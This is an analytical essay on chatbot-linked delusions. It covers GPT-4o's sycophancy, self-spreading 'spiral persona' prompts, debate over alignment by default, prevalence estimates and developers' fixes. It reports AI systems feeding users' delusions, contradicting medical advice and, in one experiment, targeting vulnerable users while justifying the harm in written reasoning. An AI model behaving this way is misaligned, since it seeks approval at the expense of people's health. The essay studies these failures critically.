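Anthropic focused on relationships, the topic with the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It wrote practice scenarios based on the ways users apply pressure, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles instead of using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a test that resumed conversations where older models had already been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic cautions that other things also changed between the models. Another Claude model did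 the grading, and it may share some of the blind spots it was looking for.

### Lopez's spiral personas

People who had never met kept arriving at the same themes of spirals, recursion and awakenings, as Thebes also noticed. Sycophancy alone should instead give each user back a version of their own obsession. Lopez tried to explain the shared themes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after going through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand.

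Lopez calls the character these accounts had in common the spiral persona. It is a chatbot character that talks of awakening, recursion and spirals and gets its user to spread it. The user reports that an AI has "awakened", then posts a manifesto on its behalf, and a project follows. Often the pair publish "seeds", short prompts that bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, or "spores", longer files that let one particular character resume in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that about half worked. By midsummer some accounts were posting almost nothing written by a human.

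Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, a few over the next few months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Lopez thinks the March 27 update was the main cause, because the increase began weeks before the sycophantic GPT-4o update that many people blamed, which OpenAI withdrew at the end of April. Another possible cause is the April 10 update, which let ChatGPT remember past chats. Users themselves credit memory, but that update also came slightly after the increase began. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI briefly retired GPT-4o.

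This dating is good detective work, but it relies on when people posted. Someone may talk to a chatbot for weeks before posting about it on Reddit, and a new forum can reveal behavior that began before the forum existed. OpenAI could check the dates against its own logs.

Lopez judged that most of these users were not psychotic. The strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Lopez was surprised that sexual or romantic roleplay was not among them.

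The word "parasitic" is contentious. Lopez applies it where the character harms its user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and adds that biological parasites don't need intentions either. One reader replied that the users may simply believe they are helping a sentient being in distress, which would be misguided altruism. The reader argued that describing them as infected is like explaining Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Another answered that the spread works the same way whether or not the beliefs are true. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that the parasite language had so far been mostly descriptive and asks what predictions follow from it.

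Lopez originally left open whether some of the characters were spreading themselves on purpose. *A Simple Model of AI “Psychosis”* drops the idea that AIs deliberately push users into mania or psychosis, because gullible characters and ordinary flattery seem to explain enough. This is close to the view of Mowshowitz, who had written that none of this was malicious or a plot, and that the variants that are good at spreading are the ones that spread. The two accounts fit together reasonably well. Training on approval helps explain why GPT-4o went along with people, and copying between users helps explain why so many ended up with the same mythology, though neither explains why that mythology was about spirals.

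### Alignment by default

In response to Hill's article, Yudkowsky argued against alignment by default, the view that training on human text and human feedback is enough to make models act in people's interests. Its supporters could point to how friendly chatbots had turned out to be, but he said that a model that talks people into insanity and tries to keep them there is pursuing a goal that is wrong by ordinary moral standards. ChatGPT will readily say that driving people crazy is bad, but Yudkowsky thought the way to learn what it prefers was to give it a chance to feed or refute someone's delusion, and that its stated views were no evidence. He also thought the people ChatGPT had helped were irrelevant, because a human who knowingly drove a few people crazy would be a bad human no matter how many others they had helped.

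A commentator called Anton concluded the opposite, that the model was aligned because it "gave the user exactly what they wanted". Mowshowitz replied that one could use the word that way, but that the right name for the result was "Misalignment By Default". A model learns the best available way to satisfy its training objective. Here the objective was largely user feedback, so the model learned to feed delusions when people asked for that. If something else earned more thumbs up, the model would do that instead.

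Anton's reply fails in the best-known cases. Torres asked for the truth and Brooks for reality checks, but neither got them. Even when a user does want the delusion, "what the user wants right now" is a very narrow view of a person's interests, and alignment by default was supposed to deliver more than that.

Yudkowsky is right to reject the strong form of the view, because one widely used model that reliably did this is a sufficient counterexample. But that doesn't show that ordinary training always produces harm. Users' reactions were only one part of GPT-4o's reward signal. Human choices favour agreement only weakly on average, and Kimi-K2 was willing after its training to tell people that their theories were worthless. Mowshowitz partly concedes the point, saying that other techniques and objectives would have produced a model that behaved differently. He also predicted that more capable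 models would do this more if developers didn't change the training. The improvement in newer models doesn't test that prediction, because developers changed the training.

The weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument is the word "knowingly". He reasoned that text that will deepen someone's insanity is easy to recognise, and that language models understand human text more than well enough to recognise it. That shows the model had the information somewhere, but not that the information played any part in writing the reply.

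Some evidence supports Yudkowsky's view. In Hua's test, GPT-4o grew more careful as the danger became physical, so it was responding to something about the user's condition. The model that Williams and colleagues trained used signs of vulnerability to decide whom to encourage. But when they let that model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Lopez's gullible character would not know either, because it shares the delusion. Yudkowsky acknowledged that whatever is inside a language model may lack a unified enough memory to "know" things, and said he could not guess whether ChatGPT ever compares its conduct with what it says about medical ethics.

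So "knowingly" goes beyond the evidence. A model that harms people in pursuit of their approval is misaligned even if it doesn't understand the harm, because it has the wrong goal.

### Was it lucky that this happened early?

In October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen linked to several people's reports of users in this state and asked whether the reports were good or bad news. Mowshowitz thought learning about the problem was definitely good news. He wrote that chatbots were, for now, driving a small number of people to "a relatively harmless level of crazy". He saw this as a warning of worse to come from models trained on simple approve-or-disapprove feedback.

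He related this to two old predictions from the rationalist community, to which he and Yudkowsky belong. The first, which he considered correct, was that AI systems would deceive, manipulate, seek power and drive people crazy, among other things, and that this would be very hard to prevent. The second was that they would mostly avoid such behaviour until they were clever enough to get away with it. He said this was wrong, and that "we are highly fortunate" that it was. GPT-4o misbehaved openly, and he thought it plausible that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better because of the alarm this raised. He worried that society can patch a problem once it has done visible damage, but then tends to assume it has gone away.

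He is right that an early, obvious failure is better than a late, hidden one. But the second prediction was about systems that understand what they are doing and choose when to act, and there is little sign that GPT-4o did either. A model that simply drifts towards approval will fail openly, because it isn't trying to hide anything. The model in the 2024 experiment didn't need to be clever to harm one user in fifty and still pass the standard tests, which is a reason to expect the next failure to be harder to notice.

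## How common and how serious is it, and have the fixes worked?

When Mowshowitz wrote in October 2025 that chatbots were driving a small number of people crazy, he had one rough public estimate to work from. OpenAI published its own figures later that month.

### A reader survey and a company's count

Scott Alexander surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten without telling them the subject beforehand, so that people who knew of a case would be no more likely to respond. He asked whether they or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% of the 4,156 respondents said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent was answering for about 150 people, or 623,400 in total, which gives a rate of roughly 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly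 rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To check the method, he also asked respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, against known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is a good check on the assumption of 150 people, but a delusion is easier to hide from friends than a name.

Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions. Six didn't sound psychotic at all, and he sorted the other 60 by history:

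- 19 people already had a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.
- 19 had other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had no known risk factors and had become cranks, but were otherwise mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factors and had become fully psychotic.

Only the last six meet his strict definition. They are a tenth of the cases, so his strict estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year. In a country the size of the United States, that would be about 3,400 people a year, compared with 34,000 under the loose definition.

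The strict estimate therefore depends on six second-hand descriptions in which the respondent did not mention earlier trouble. It also leaves out vulnerable people whom a chatbot pushed into a first psychosis, and Mowshowitz thinks they should count. Adding everyone with risk factors but no earlier psychosis gives at most 25 of the 60, or about 1 in 24,000.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from the company's own traffic that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the categories. City AM's *ChatGPT* converted the 0.07% to roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies 800 million weekly users. At that total,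 each 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. A man with schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about his voices is in the 0.07% even if it answers him perfectly. Some people in that group may not be ill at all, because OpenAI has to accept false alarms to catch enough real cases.

### Are OpenAI's figures too low?

Mowshowitz had hoped for a usable estimate but didn't think he got one. He objected that OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is at most a tenth of the rate of psychosis and mania in the general population. He reasoned that either OpenAI's tools miss most cases or most people with these conditions don't let them show in their messages. He made the same objection to the suicide figure, since around 5% of people are suicidal in a given year and OpenAI found only 0.15%.

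But OpenAI's figure is weekly, while the 5% covers a whole year. If every suicidal person told ChatGPT about it in exactly one week a year, the weekly share would be 5% divided by 52, or about 0.1%, which is less than OpenAI found. If they each told it in ten weeks a year, the share would be about 1%, and OpenAI would be detecting roughly a sixth of the cases. OpenAI's figure also covers only explicit planning or intent, which is much narrower than suicidal thoughts.

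The same goes for psychosis. Many people with a psychotic illness are well in most weeks, or use ChatGPT only for unrelated things such as recipes. Suppose that 0.7% of users have such an illness and one in ten of them shows it in a message in a given week. A perfect detector would then flag 0.07% of users that week, so we can't judge the detection from the gap. Mowshowitz was right that one can't do much with these numbers. Weekly figures from before and after each model change would be far more useful, because the number of users who were already ill shouldn't jump on the day of an update.

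### What doctors have recorded

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder and read the matches by hand. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of all 215,712 people. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots harmlessly.

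The 0.013% figure is probably too low, because a case counted only if a doctor heard about the chatbot and wrote it down. It is a share of patients over three years, so there is no reason to expect it to match OpenAI's finding that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, although Bergson and colleagues say the two converge.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than in the other two groups. Yet the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Both findings can be true because psychosis often builds for a while before anyone treats it. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Those three previously healthy people out of 28 are a similar proportion to Alexander's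 six in 60, though both numbers are tiny.

Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That fits the idea that GPT-4o was unusually harmful, but chatbot use was also growing and doctors were starting to hear about the problem. The researchers say their design can't establish causation.

One patient's case can support both sides. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated the young woman who believed she had reached her dead brother. GPT-4o first told her it could not replace him, but after she pressed it through a sleepless night, it told her, "You're not crazy." Her doctors read the logs and concluded that it had helped the delusion form. Three months later she relapsed. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted stimulants and lost sleep while travelling, and ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The delusions came back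 largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests that it was not the only cause.

Keith Sakata told Slow Boring about a dozen inpatients, many of whom had risk factors such as drug use, pregnancy or infection. He holds that AI only unmasks psychosis, and he compared it to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but don't give it to every smoker. That is an odd comparison for someone who denies that AI causes psychosis, because smoking is a well-known cause of lung cancer even though it works by raising the risk.

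*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, is more cautious, concluding that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse. It is clearly right about causation, but the evidence that chatbots make psychosis worse is somewhat better. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, and contradicting medical advice can do harm whatever caused the delusions. Still, we can't tell from a case report how the patient would have done without the chatbot.

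### Is it bad to become a crank?

If full psychosis in a healthy person is rare, the seriousness of the problem depends largely on the milder cases. Thebes, who found most of the alarm overblown, advised some care in long chats with GPT-4o but warned against rules such as never sending more than five messages per conversation. Mowshowitz agreed that this rule was "way too paranoid" but called Thebes's general attitude "far too cavalier". He objected most to the idea that a strange new belief or attachment to a chatbot is no concern until somebody can point to concrete harm.

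Thebes has a point about strange beliefs. Alexander has a relative who is working on an alternative to Darwinism based on quantum mechanics. He is also happily married, retired from a successful business and generally likeable. Chatbots have made the theory easier to work on, and nobody seems worse off. A rule that counted him as a casualty would also count a large part of the population.

Mowshowitz's case is stronger when it concerns the developer. Adults may believe what they like, but a company whose product regularly turns people into cranks or occultists has, as he put it, "messed up" and needs to fix it. The company can't wait for proof of harm in each case, because the people affected are often the last to notice. Allan Brooks, for example, felt wonderful for much of the three weeks or so that he believed he was a great mathematician.

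In the same issue, Mowshowitz called the craziness so far "relatively harmless", which fits poorly with calling it a tragedy. Almost anything is relatively harmless compared with what he fears from more capable AI, but the phrase was a poor choice two months after he had written about Adam Raine's death.

A Techdirt article questions all claims that chatbots cause suicide. It cites a psychiatrist who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, none of whom had told him they intended to harm themselves, and a review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied such intent in the week or month before. It argues that if specialists can't predict a suicide, lawyers and pundits can't know that a chatbot caused one, but it accepts that a chatbot can make a crisis worse.

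This is a good argument against certainty, but people who understand suicide so poorly also can't rule out that a chatbot made the difference. The review also gives a better reason than Mowshowitz's for distrusting OpenAI's 0.15% figure, since a count of explicit messages will miss people who hide their intentions.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, with help from more than 170 clinicians, and reported the results on October 27. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and used them to train the model and measure its compliance rate, the share of test conversations in which the answer meets OpenAI's written standard. Clinicians separately compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's.

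| Type of conversation | Compliance rate, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer (677 answers) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer (507 answers) |

Mowshowitz welcomed the update but thought the jump from 27% to 92% "sounds suspiciously like overfitting or training on the test", meaning the model might have learned to pass this test without getting much better at the real task. The failure rate on the test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians saw a drop of only 39%.

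The two comparisons' different baselines don't explain the gap between them. In Tim Hua's experiment, August's GPT-5 did much better with delusional users than GPT-4o did, so an improvement measured against GPT-4o should look larger, not smaller.

The choice of test cases explains more of the rise. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The 27% was therefore low by design, and some of the rise would probably have happened with any new model, even one that was no better overall.

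The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of answers, and this kind of noise makes a real improvement look smaller. If each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random, they would agree about 75% of the time. If truly bad answers then fell from 30% to 3%, the clinicians would report a fall from 36% to about 17%, so a 90% reduction would look like one of roughly 52%.

So OpenAI could have gotten these results without training on the test. But it used the same guides to teach the model and to grade it, so the 92% mostly shows that the model learned OpenAI's rules. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, and by those, the model still gave about three-fifths as many undesired answers as GPT-4o in hard conversations about psychosis and mania. Platformer reasonably concluded that OpenAI still had "a ways to go".

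OpenAI also estimated that bad answers in real use had fallen by 65% to 80%. Mowshowitz pointed out that harm may not have fallen as much, since a good answer often comes after the damage is done. Alexander Taylor, for example, received crisis resources on the day he died. Mowshowitz also suspected that the standard was more about protecting the company than helping the user.

OpenAI's published example is better than that suggests. When a user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model first replies outright that no aircraft can do so, which on the central point is the bluntness Yudkowsky wanted. It then offers calming exercises and suggests turning to a doctor or a friend.

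### GPT-4o's slow retirement

For the users most at risk, the model they talked to probably mattered more than any update to GPT-5. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers in August 2025 and later began rerouting sensitive conversations from it to GPT-5. Mowshowitz reported that users hated this too, and noted that the people demanding GPT-4o tended to be those it had already harmed or was likely to harm.

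OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that users had wanted more time and had liked the model's warmth, but that newer models now offered similar warmth and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention delusions or lawsuits. The 0.1% figure understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, because most users don't pay and so couldn't choose it.

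Three days before the removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on people making their own replacements in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use it through the API, where OpenAI plans to shut down the last two of the main text versions on January 14, 2027.

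The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after the model's removal, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in October in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter denied that this was stubbornness, delusion or illness. Another, BlueBeba, complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o too old to keep and too valuable to release, and proposed that the company publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that people could run it themselves. But nobody could reroute, correct or withdraw a published copy, and the people most eager to run it would include those whom rerouting was meant to protect.

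### Should a chatbot keep its distance, or hang up?

Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI that October because he expected more of Anthropic. Anthropic had given Claude a memory of past conversations and told it to be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached to or dependent on Claude, "who can only serve as an AI assistant". The instructions told Claude to keep a professional emotional distance and listed warning signs of dependency, including a user saying that talking to Claude helps.

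Mowshowitz thought that the claim about what Claude can be was false, and that the warning signs would catch harmless remarks and spoil ordinary conversations. He saw little need for the warning signs because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least sycophantic models, Anthropic already limited the length of conversations, and its customers were not like OpenAI's. He suggested that if Anthropic was still worried, it could run a separate program to look for unhealthy conversations and leave the rest alone. He did praise another instruction, which told Claude to ignore any memory that discourages honest feedback.

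Mowshowitz is persuasive about "talking to you helps", which a person might say to any good listener. But he had no data on how many Claude users were becoming dependent, and he admitted that Anthropic's staff might know more than he did. Low sycophancy may also protect people less than he assumed. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance found Claude sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, and GPT-4o's admirers miss its warmth at least as much as its praise. Mowshowitz also endorsed the view of Anthropic's Amanda Askell that romantic relationships with AI are clearly more concerning than AI erotica. Anyone who accepts that view has reason to take attachment seriously, even if these instructions were a clumsy way to do it.

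Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the more drastic step of ending conversations with suicidal users. Mowshowitz called this the best way to avoid blame. He said family, friends and therapists face a similar dilemma, since anyone who tries to help a suicidal person may be held responsible for what follows, and the safe course is to leave the problem to someone else. He doubted that ending the conversation would help suicidal users, and it would do nothing for delusional users who are not suicidal, whom he considered most of the problem.

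Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, though neither he nor Recht had outcome data. Recht's proposal does address a real problem, because the safeguards failed in Adam Raine's long conversations. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, suggested the milder remedy of having ChatGPT nudge users to start a new chat and keeping support staff on call. That would address conversation length without abandoning the user. OpenAI has since reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations, judged by its own standard.

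### Newer models

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored higher than earlier versions on its tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. Bergson and colleagues also cite evidence of improvement from outside OpenAI, in simulations where GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise.

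OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. It improved significantly in conversations about self-harm and violence where the danger is clear only from the whole exchange, not from any single message. It also improved on self-harm and emotional reliance when OpenAI tested it against stricter rules for users under 18.

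Those self-harm conversations are closer to the real cases than a test with one alarming message. But OpenAI still writes the standard, and it warns against comparing scores across system cards because the tests and graders change. Newer models still gave harmful replies when Moore and colleagues replayed real transcripts to them. None of these tests tracks actual users over time, so they can't show whether fewer users become ill.
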